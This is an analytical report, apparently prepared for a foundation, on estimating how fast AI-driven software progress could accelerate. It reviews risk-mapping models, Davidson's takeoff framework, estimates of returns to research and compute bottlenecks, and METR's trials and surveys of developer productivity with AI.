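The intelligence explosion module combines the software and hardware routes, and its result feeds into the takeoff speed module. MTAIR measures takeoff speed by economic growth once HLMI has matured, so its definition is closest to Christiano's. If there is an explosion, growth keeps accelerating until it approaches physical limits; otherwise, the economy settles into a new, faster growth rate. The team planned to estimate this rate from the agricultural and industrial revolutions and then adjust it for how hard it is to improve intelligence further. Before that adjustment, the two revolutions suggest that the economy would double every few days or weeks.

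The post describes both modules as affecting takeoff speed, but lists only the intelligence explosion and the general arguments about intelligence as inputs to it. If the list is right, a sudden jump would affect who has the most powerful AI, because one project would get there first, but wouldn't directly affect economic growth. The team should probably have added an arrow or changed the description. Readers can find this kind of mistake only if a model lists its inputs.

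The map also can't contain loops, so it treats an intelligence explosion as a yes-or-no question instead of simulating one. This makes it less useful to the foundation, which needs to know how many months the gap would last. The team acknowledged other simplifications, such as treating intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as roughly the same thing. In its example, a language model's accuracy on a test rises only from 99% to 99.9%, but the better model might be able to plan a year ahead instead of a day.

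### How much of the quantitative stage was completed

The team built the map in Analytica, a program for drawing influence diagrams and running Monte Carlo simulations on them. It intended to ask experts for probabilities, let users replace these with their own, and calculate the chances of different outcomes. In 2021 the team was still planning most of this work.

Experts might mean different things by terms such as "high-level machine intelligence", so *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* proposed starting with card sorting, a method from anthropology and sociology. An expert receives cards with terms from AI safety, arranges them in groups, and explains the arrangement. The team would compare the groupings to find out where experts think about the subject differently before asking for probabilities. It had tried card sorting only on its own members and hadn't found a way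 to summarise the results without long discussions.

By June 2022 the team had an initial software version that could take in probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) presents the team's quantitative model, which covers much less than the map. The model has about 150 objects and combines Carlsmith's six estimates with broader arguments about how far to trust them. Its expert probabilities come from reviewers whom the funder Open Philanthropy had asked to assess Carlsmith's report, not from the planned elicitation. Takeoff speed isn't one of its inputs. MTAIR produced a detailed qualitative map and a working model of one argument, but it doesn't seem to have published a forecast of takeoff speed from the full map.

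When the team increased the uncertainty around each of Carlsmith's estimates in the working model, the median combined probability fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean barely changed. A funder comparing expected benefits needs the mean, so being less sure of the inputs wouldn't be a reason to worry less.

### Maps built by language models

Experts take 200 to 400 hours to build a model like MTAIR's, according to an estimate in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Meyer's (2025) thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*. The thesis presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to do this work. AMTAIR first extracts an argument's claims and how they depend on each other, then adds probabilities to make a Bayesian network. This lets a person correct the structure before probabilities are added. According to the chapter, MTAIR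 collected probabilities through structured expert interviews, but this seems inconsistent with MTAIR's own account of testing its methods only internally.

To see how well people do this task, Meyer had Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer independently map a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. Each person took four to six hours, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes. According to *Appendix M* of the thesis, the two people agreed on about 85% of the main causal relationships, but their probabilities correlated at only about 0.6, and some differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Meyer points out that a phrase like "may intensify cyber warfare" could reasonably mean anything from 40% to 70%.

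The evidence on AMTAIR's own accuracy is weaker. The appendix reports a structural F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented items, of about 0.75 to 0.80 out of 1 for well-structured arguments. It also reports that AMTAIR's probabilities were within 15 percentage points of expert estimates 70% of the time. But the main text leaves comprehensive validation to future work and only describes what an assessment would probably find, so these figures deserve little weight. Even a network that copied a paper's argument perfectly would repeat its mistakes, such as overlooking one route to an intelligence explosion.

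Language models can also suggest new subquestions. In a session at the 2023 forecasting conference Manifest, half the participants wrote subquestions for hard questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half judged the subquestions by making forecasts with them, without knowing that a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 had written some. *The promise of conditional forecasting* reports that the model's subquestions were more informative on average than the human-written ones. The test was very small, but current models are far more capable, so it is worth repeating with more people and questions.

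### A large map or a small model

The main argument for a large map is that it shows connections a small model leaves out. Someone who thinks cheap chips would speed up both software and hardware research can check whether the map includes that connection.

Putting numbers on a large map is much harder. In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no factor that depends on three others needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. No expert can give careful answers to that many questions, and the answers go out of date as AI improves.

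People can check a small model much more thoroughly than a large one. Meyer's thesis, for example, lists six probabilities for Carlsmith's argument and gives their product as about 5%. A reader who multiplies them gets 6.4%. When research fellows worked through MTAIR's 2023 model in a workshop, several suggested splitting one of its steps in two, because that step mixed the difficulty of building aligned AI with the likelihood of building misaligned AI.

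A model can also help people agree. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan. This account comes from people who saw the process first-hand and favour such models. Decommissioning an oil platform is a much more familiar problem than an intelligence explosion, so a model of AI may not help people agree as much.

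More detail can help a model. Krys, who builds detailed risk models with experts, has found that asking them about narrow parts works better than asking about the overall risk. But Krys treats the reliability of combining their answers as a separate question, and each additional part makes that reliability harder to check.

The foundation's staff should first sketch a large map without numbers and use it to decide what a small model can leave out. For each omitted connection, they should note whether including it would probably make the gap longer or shorter. The small model should be a feedback model because they need to estimate the gap in months. It could start with three quantities: how much research AI does, how much computing power is available for experiments, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

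## Takeoff speed split into measurable parts

The foundation's staff can use an existing feedback model, Tom Davidson's 2023 framework, which links AI's share of research to the speed of progress. Later work has reduced the framework's software part to an equation that they can compare with data.

### Distance divided by speed

Davidson estimates the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The unit of distance is *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If new algorithms let a company train an equally good model on half the chips, each chip provides twice as much effective compute. A company can also raise effective compute by buying chips that do more calculations per dollar or by spending more on chips. Effective compute is the product of these three factors, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs.

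The distance runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that training the second kind of AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, but anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. The evidence is thin. OpenAI's training run for GPT-3 was about 300 times larger than the one for GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the distance, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. Comparing people's brain sizes with their IQ scores suggests a factor of about 100, after what Davidson calls "extrapolating heroically". The brain comparison leaves out the possibility that AI will be far better at some tasks than others, which would let a limited system automate a fifth of the work early and make the distance longer. On the other hand, companies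 find it hard to hand over part of a job without reorganising the rest, so an AI that can readily take over a fifth of the work might be almost good enough to take over all of it.

Davidson expected human effort and investment alone to raise effective compute about tenfold every two years, or 10,000-fold in eight years. In a fuller simulation with more bottlenecks, the same increase took twelve years. Allowing AI to help with research and raise economic output cut this to five. If AI automates half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and research output doubles. If AI then does its own half in almost unlimited quantities, output could rise as much as eightfold before the human tasks limit it.

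Those five years come from using Davidson's best guess for every input. When Davidson drew the inputs at random 10,000 times, the median was 2.9 years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median is lower partly because Davidson rejected draws in which AI should already have automated more work than it had, and those draws tended to have long distances. When Davidson varied one input at a time, the answer depended most on the effective compute needed for full automation, followed by the distance. There is little evidence about either. The framework also leaves out training data and delays in putting new systems to use.

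This interval is too early for the foundation, whose twelve months begin only when AI does nearly all the research at a leading company. By then, software could change faster than the other inputs, because new chip designs and factories take time. The staff can therefore start with a model in which only software improves.

### The software loop in one equation

Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, defined so that doubling *S* lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. Let *R* be research effort and *c* a constant that sets the starting speed. Then:

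growth rate of S = c × R × S^(−1/r)

The last term represents ideas getting harder to find as software improves. The returns to research effort, *r*, introduced at the start of this report, can now be defined exactly as the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. The equation assumes that nothing is lost by working in parallel, so ten researchers achieve as much in a month as one does in ten months.

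Research takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose AI does all the labour, and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to *S* because each chip can run more of them. If experiment compute stays fixed and labour's share of research is *a*, then R = S^a, so doubling the AI workforce multiplies research effort by 2^a. Putting this into the first equation gives:

growth rate of S = c × S^(a − 1/r)

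Each time *S* doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(a − 1/r), so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long. Progress accelerates only if a × r is greater than 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If *a* is 1, so that experiment compute doesn't matter, and *r* is 2, the multiplier is 0.71. The doublings take 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 months and so on, and any number of them would fit within about 20 months. If *r* is 0.7 instead, the multiplier is 1.35, so the second doubling takes about 8 months, the third takes 11, and progress slows down. If *r* is 2 but *a* is only 0.5, the multiplier is exactly 1. Every doubling then takes six months, so progress doesn't accelerate, even though ideas are no harder to find than in the first case.

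The first case can't continue for long, because it would produce infinitely efficient software in under two years. The fourth doubling would take less time than a three-month training run, and the seventeenth would take less than a day. As software approaches the best that a fixed set of chips can do, *r* has to fall towards zero. Large teams also duplicate work. If doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 41%, for instance, and *r* is still 2, the multiplier is 0.84 and the doublings take 38 months in total.

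The equation also treats smarter AI as just more AI. But infinite copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world, as Ho and Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article for Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI trends.

### Returns to software research

If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software becomes four times as efficient in a year while research effort doubles, *r* is 2, because efficiency has doubled twice and effort once.

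*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, March 2025) collects estimates of *r* from several fields. In image recognition, the compute needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared this with the number of researchers publishing in the field and estimated *r* at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates were 0.8 for chess programs and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. These figures leave out some improvements that developers make after training, and entirely new abilities. Eth and Davidson thought each omission might justify doubling *r*, and their best guess was roughly 1 to 4. The top of that range depends heavily on judgment, since the estimate for image recognition, the most relevant field on their list, was only 1.4.

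Epoch AI's later estimates of *r* depend heavily on how analysts measure research effort. When Ho and Whitfill counted published papers, they got about 1.9 for language models, with the range of 1.07 to 3.21 that Chan and colleagues quote. They also tried using OpenAI's staff and computing power. Each year from 2022 to 2025, staff grew about 2.3-fold, spending on compute about 3.7-fold, and training efficiency roughly threefold. With compute given two thirds of the weight, *r* comes to about 0.96, half the other estimate. Both measures miss useful research from elsewhere, such as a technique from computer vision that language models now rely on. If that outside research grew more slowly than the research Ho and Whitfill counted, the true *r* is higher.

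In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) measures how efficiently companies can run models rather than train them, because this determines how many AI researchers they can have. The estimate is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. It relies mainly on the falling price of getting a fixed score on graduate-level science questions from models that anyone can download. Excluding hardware improvements, that price fell about 3.2-fold a year, but the data covers few models and only about a year and a half. Tadepalli also divides by staff growth alone. Including compute with Ho and Whitfill's weights would lower the estimate to about 0.8.

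Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get an *r* of 1 by assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The efficiency figure covers only pretraining. For the whole process of building a model, they cite a tenfold yearly gain from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which would raise *r* to 2.1. Much of the conflict between these estimates is about what counts as software progress and what counts as research, and more years of the same data wouldn't settle it.

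### Labour and experiment compute

If a company divides its research budget efficiently, *a* equals the share it spends on labour. Ho and Whitfill guess that leading AI companies spend 59% to 75% on compute, which puts *a* at about a third. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending in general. A third is the better starting point, because AI companies use far more computing power per researcher than most industries do. If *a* is a third, progress accelerates only if *r* is above 3, compared with 1.4 if *a* is 0.7.

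The table shows how many times as long each doubling takes as the one before. Numbers below 1 mean that progress accelerates.

| Source of *r* | *r* | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.7 | *a* = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 1.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill, from papers on language models | 1.89 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 1.15 |
| Eth and Davidson, top of their range | 4 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

All of this assumes that *a* stays the same as AI labour becomes plentiful. Whether it does depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily a company can replace compute with labour or the reverse. If the elasticity is 1, *a* is constant. If it is above 1, *a* rises towards 1 as the AI workforce grows, and experiment compute matters less. If it is below 1, *a* falls towards 0, and the shortage of compute eventually stops the acceleration.

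Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimate was 2.58, which means compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other. When Whitfill and Wu instead assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, because those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

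Data from the same companies and years therefore supports opposite conclusions, and it is too rough to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the elasticity if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

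Other arguments don't depend on this data. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. A huge AI workforce could also catch bugs before experiments start and stop experiments as soon as the results are clear. But researchers already extrapolate from small experiments, and in Whitfill and Wu's model, extrapolation removes the bottleneck only if AI keeps getting better at it.

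A shortage of compute might also take effect too late to matter to the foundation. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, low enough for compute to become the limit eventually. Even so, unlimited AI labour would first make software progress about 30 times faster, enough to fit ten years of progress into four months. With the same elasticity, the maximum speedup is 32-fold if compute starts with half the weight in research and less than eightfold if it starts with two thirds.

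Experiment compute won't stay fixed, either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. That growth makes little difference to a three-month gap, but over two years the stock would grow about elevenfold.

### How much room software has left

The loop stops when no efficiency gains are left, so the staff also need to know how many doublings remain. Eth and Davidson compare AI training with human learning. They estimate that a brain does about 10^24 calculations between birth and age 30, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used nearly 10^26. Matching the brain would make training about 100 times more efficient, which is between six and seven doublings. They expect the difference to be larger by the time AI automates research, because training runs keep growing. The comparison depends on a rough guess about how much calculation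 the brain does, and it doesn't account for whatever evolution built into the brain before birth.

A hundredfold cap on efficiency gains would hardly affect the fastest case above. With *a* at 1, *r* at 2 and a first doubling of six months, software becomes 100 times as efficient after about 18 months, most of the way to the 20-month limit. A fourfold cap would end the acceleration after ten months.

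Some parts of the software probably do have limits that low. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, and so can become at most twice as fast. Similarly, if two stages of training use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double. Because they expect AI to be better at some parts of the work than others, they expect it to cause spurts of growth that fade.

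Many software improvements may also need more compute before they help much. Tadepalli cites experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from improvements whose benefit depends on the scale of training and only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. If future innovations are similar, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could discover excellent algorithms but be unable to use most of their potential. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected runs to get larger. In that case, they might find different improvements if compute stopped growing. Historical data can't show which explanation is right, because training compute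 grew throughout the period.

### Tasks that resist automation

So far, AI has done all the research. Tadepalli's model drops this assumption and divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. An intelligence explosion then has two requirements: AI must become efficient enough at the tasks it can already do, and it must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. If *L* is the number of human researchers and *α* is the share of tasks that AI can do, research effort can never exceed:

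L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. At that value, even unlimited AI labour could raise research effort at most sixfold if half the tasks were automated, and about 370-fold if 90% were. Davidson's eightfold limit comes from the same formula with a slightly higher elasticity.

No one has published a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the rate of automation from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Better software accounts for about 46% of that growth, and more computing power for the rest. Tadepalli then uses the times people took to do 96 of METR's test tasks. If research tasks have a similar spread of lengths, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. On this basis, the returns for taking over new tasks are 3.45 (95%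 range 0.60 to 8.22), where anything above 1 is fast enough.

When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random, both requirements held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, particularly because the model leaves out experiment compute. AI's efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of cases, so tasks that resist automation seem to be the smaller obstacle. But this result assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. If some ten-minute judgments resist automation for years, people will keep doing more of the work than the time horizon suggests.

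For the foundation, these tasks mainly affect when the twelve months begin, by which point people will do less than 1% of the research. Under the formula, when 1% of tasks are left, research effort could be more than 100,000 times what people alone could manage, or 100 times if the tasks can't substitute for one another at all.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the need for the missing list of tasks by asking how much a better model raises research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model gains about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. With an *r* of 1, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that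 Claude made them about four times as productive. That is only 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

Their conclusion depends on *r*. With Epoch AI's figure of tenfold software progress a year, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% is enough. The fourfold figure is a self-reported *labour uplift*, or how many times faster people work with AI than without it. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Even if it were accurate and applied to all research labour, total research effort would rise only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point, because labour is about a third of that effort. This is below both thresholds. METR's 2026 measurement of progress at Anthropic gives another way to check such surveys.

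### Research judgment as a separate input

A researcher with good judgment learns more from the same computing power by choosing better experiments. The AI Futures Project calls this judgment *research taste* and makes it a separate input in its December 2025 model (AI Futures, 2025). In the model, AI first automates coding and then research taste. Research effort equals taste multiplied by the rate at which a company can run experiments, which depends on coding labour and experiment compute. Software then improves according to the same kind of equation as before, with ideas getting harder to find.

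Suppose each doubling of effective compute doubles research taste *m* times. Once the supply of coders is no longer a constraint and compute is fixed, the number of experiments is fixed too. Research effort then becomes R = S^m, so *m* replaces *a*, and progress accelerates if m × r is greater than 1. This can happen even if extra labour is useless without extra compute, because better taste makes each experiment more valuable. The effects of taste and labour can also combine. In the earlier example with *r* at 2 and *a* at 0.5, progress no longer accelerated. Adding an *m* of 0.25 would lower the multiplier from 1 to 0.84, and progress would accelerate again.

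With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, improving taste had a 38% chance of being enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Many of the other simulations also reached superintelligence quickly, and the median time from automated coding to superintelligence was five years. The new model's forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than that of the AI 2027 models, largely because its estimate of the speedup from partly automated research was smaller.

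Researchers have little data on *m*. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This shows that taste is improving, but it doesn't measure how much faster a company would progress by following the better decisions, which researchers need to know to estimate *m*. The 20-month delay in ronbodkin's adapted model suggests that the value of *m* could matter a great deal.

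### From the parts to a number of months

To estimate the gap, the foundation's staff need three numbers: how long the first doubling takes once AI does the research, how much longer or shorter each doubling is than the one before, and how many doublings lie between the two events in their question. Suppose there are five doublings and the first takes one month, the figure Eth and Davidson use as an illustration. With Ho and Whitfill's *r* of 1.89, the gap is then 2.9 months if experiment compute doesn't matter and 6.7 months if labour's share is a third. Progress accelerates in the first case and slows in the second, but the standby team is useful in both. If the first doubling takes six months instead, the gaps are 17 and 40 months, and the foundation could wait to set up a team in either case.

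Whether progress accelerates or slows down matters more if the distance is longer. With ten doublings and a first doubling of one month, covering the distance takes 3.5 months in the accelerating case and 20 months in the slowing case. The published estimates focus on whether progress will accelerate, so the staff will have to estimate the starting speed and the number of doublings largely for themselves.

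## Turn each part into a study that can be done

The foundation's staff still need the starting speed, which is how long software takes to double in efficiency once AI does the research. Nobody can measure that yet, but a team could measure how much AI speeds up research now and track how that figure changes as AI does more of the work. Researchers have tried this in several ways and got answers ranging from a slowdown to a thirteenfold gain, partly because they measured different things.

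### From a branch to a study

The first step is to define the quantity to be measured. "AI makes our researchers four times as productive" could mean that they finish the same tasks in a quarter of the time, that their work is worth four times as much, or that the company's AI improves four times as fast. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, suggests a more precise reading, in which the company would be indifferent between its present situation and one where staff had no AI but did four hours of work for every hour they work now. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to another common measure, the fraction of work that AI does, because AI changes which work a company does. The foundation's own question has this problem. It measures time from the point when people do less than 1% of the research, and a company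 could reach that point by giving AI thousands of minor new tasks. The foundation's staff should therefore fix the list of tasks in advance.

Next, they need a stand-in, something observable that moves with the quantity they care about. Each kind of study offers a different one.

| Kind of study | What it can show about research speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether AI changes how long people take on particular tasks | Slow and costly, and people may refuse to work without AI |
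| Benchmark | How AI compares with people on identical tasks | The tasks are usually tidier than real work |
| Staff survey | Effects across a whole job, including work that no test covers | People judge their own speed badly |
| Company records | How much staff produced in their normal work | Output can grow without becoming more useful, and outsiders rarely see the records |
| Historical comparison | Whether the pace of discovery has changed | Other causes may explain the change, and secret discoveries are missing |
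| Expert forecast | What people expect in conditions that don't exist yet | Nobody can check the answers for years |

Before collecting data, the staff should write down what they would do after each possible result. Suppose, as before, that there are five doublings between their two events. To fit into twelve months at a steady pace, each doubling must take 2.4 months. Training efficiency has recently tripled each year, or doubled every 7.6 months, so the standby team makes sense only if software progress becomes about three times as fast. If labour's share of research is a third and experiment compute is fixed, that would take a 27-fold labour uplift. A study that can only distinguish an uplift of 1.5 from one of 2.5 wouldn't change the grant. The staff would do better to pay for repeated measurements that show a trend, or for better evidence on labour's share.

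METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot that shows how to do this by collecting forecasts. They asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten *superforecasters*, generalists with a strong record on short-range questions, how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. They defined this as effective compute growing as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Participants then forecast again, assuming that AI had achieved particular results. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%. If AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, neither group's forecasts would change much, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

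A funder with these answers would pay for month-long test projects rather than another set of day-long ones. The projects would mainly inform the superforecasters, though, since the experts' median barely moved. The projects also wouldn't settle how faster progress would affect the world. The experts gave medians above 18% to each of four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use doubling within a year, and the superforecasters gave less than 0.5%. Asking both groups to suppose a threefold acceleration did not close that gap. The study had only 18 participants, so all of these medians could change a lot in a larger one.

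Then the staff should check cost, time and access. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid developers $150 an hour for 246 tasks that took two hours on average, or about $74,000 in total. METR (2026) paid participants roughly $50,000 for a survey of 349 technical workers. It published that survey about three months after starting it, but its second developer trial took six months. If the foundation's staff began in December 2026, they could report survey results before the board's deadline of 31 March, but not trial results. Neither study would cover researchers at AI companies unless the companies agreed to take part.

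A question needs no further splitting once a single team could answer it with the people, data and money available. "How much does AI speed up AI research?" is still too broad, but one team could measure how much less time experienced developers need for their own tasks when they can use AI. Dividing that question further into debugging, testing and documentation would require many more tasks without helping the board decide.

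### METR's trials of experienced developers

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers for METR's first trial, who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. METR told Marcus (*AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, 2025) that one of its aims was to learn how close AI was to automating the job of a research engineer at an AI lab.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submissions, which can rise simply because AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces. The study avoided this problem by defining the tasks before the coin flip.

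Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Relying on opinion would have given the wrong direction for the effect. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%.

The result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their code so well that AI had less to contribute. It doesn't show that AI slows down researchers at AI companies, and it's a poor guide to what current models do.

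In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero effect. METR believes the real gains were larger, because many of the people and tasks that AI helps most never entered the trial.

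Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that take 2 hours either way. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI nearly doubles the developer's speed. If the developer keeps the long task out, the trial will show no effect.

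This had already happened to some extent in the first trial. The participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. By the second trial, some developers wouldn't take part at all, and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

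*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how much the missing tasks and people could have changed the trial's result. The trial's overall speedup was about 6%, and assumptions chosen to favour large speedups raise it to between 20% and 25%. Even on those assumptions, the trial doesn't support the twofold and threefold gains that people report in surveys.

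METR has considered several replacements. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop them from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less like their normal work. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would also keep people from withholding tasks, but even more people would refuse to join. Whichever design a team chooses, the team should count the people who decline and ask participants which tasks they held back. If either number rises, the trial may be measuring only the work people don't mind doing without AI.

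### Felt speed, value and lines of code

In its 2026 survey, METR asked people separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. The two gains can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build, in an hour, an interactive chart that would have taken two days by hand. If the chart hardly matters to the project, the gain in value is small despite the gain in speed.

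Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Staff polls at Anthropic and OpenAI have the same basic weakness, because respondents have to imagine a month of work without AI.

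A survey team can check for inflated answers by asking about both speed and value and by comparing a sample of answers with finished work. METR recommends questions about value, such as how many months the respondent would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. It also suggests asking managers, who have to decide whether the tools are worth paying for.

Measuring productivity gains from records instead of opinions still leaves room for error. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and the estimated gains ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. Several staff members estimated their own gains for a few days, and all gave lower figures than the model. The records also cover only the part of the day when people chose to use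 AI. Someone who codes four times as fast with AI for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times over the whole day.

Company output is harder to interpret still. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asks what this implies for a researcher's total output. If *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of working time that went on coding before AI, a standard economic model gives:

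labour uplift = M^β

With *M* at 8 and *β* at a half, the uplift is 2.83, even if AI helps only with code. It stays within 3% of that figure across a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can substitute for other research work. It depends much more on *β*, which Kwa sets at a half after asking people what seemed reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9 if coding took 30% of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took 70%.

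The extra code may also be worth less than the old code. Data from METR's first trial suggests, very roughly, that AI made code 1.8 times as long for the same job. Correcting for that lowers the uplift to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. Research as a whole speeds up by less, because it also needs computing power. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that labour has 55% of the weight, in which case an uplift of 2.5 makes research 1.7 times as fast. If labour has a third of the weight, the same uplift makes research 1.4 times as fast. Both are well short of the threefold pace that would justify the standby team.

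### Measuring the choice of experiments

Counting code is a poor measure of research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments. The AI Futures Project's forecasters had to guess how fast this skill improves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of it directly. It gives an AI system a research problem, such as choosing the best data for training a language model, and tests how well the system designs experiments and learns from the results.

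The model being tested only describes the experiments. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so a model can't score well just by being a better programmer. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt the eight tasks under the same conditions, with at least two experts per task, and compared each model with the best human attempt.

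If the best human takes 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model gets there in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the human efficiency, equivalent to matching the human's 40-hour score in about 17 hours. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. The 95% range for its efficiency is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differ so much between tasks. Adding new tasks would narrow the range much more than repeating the same eight.

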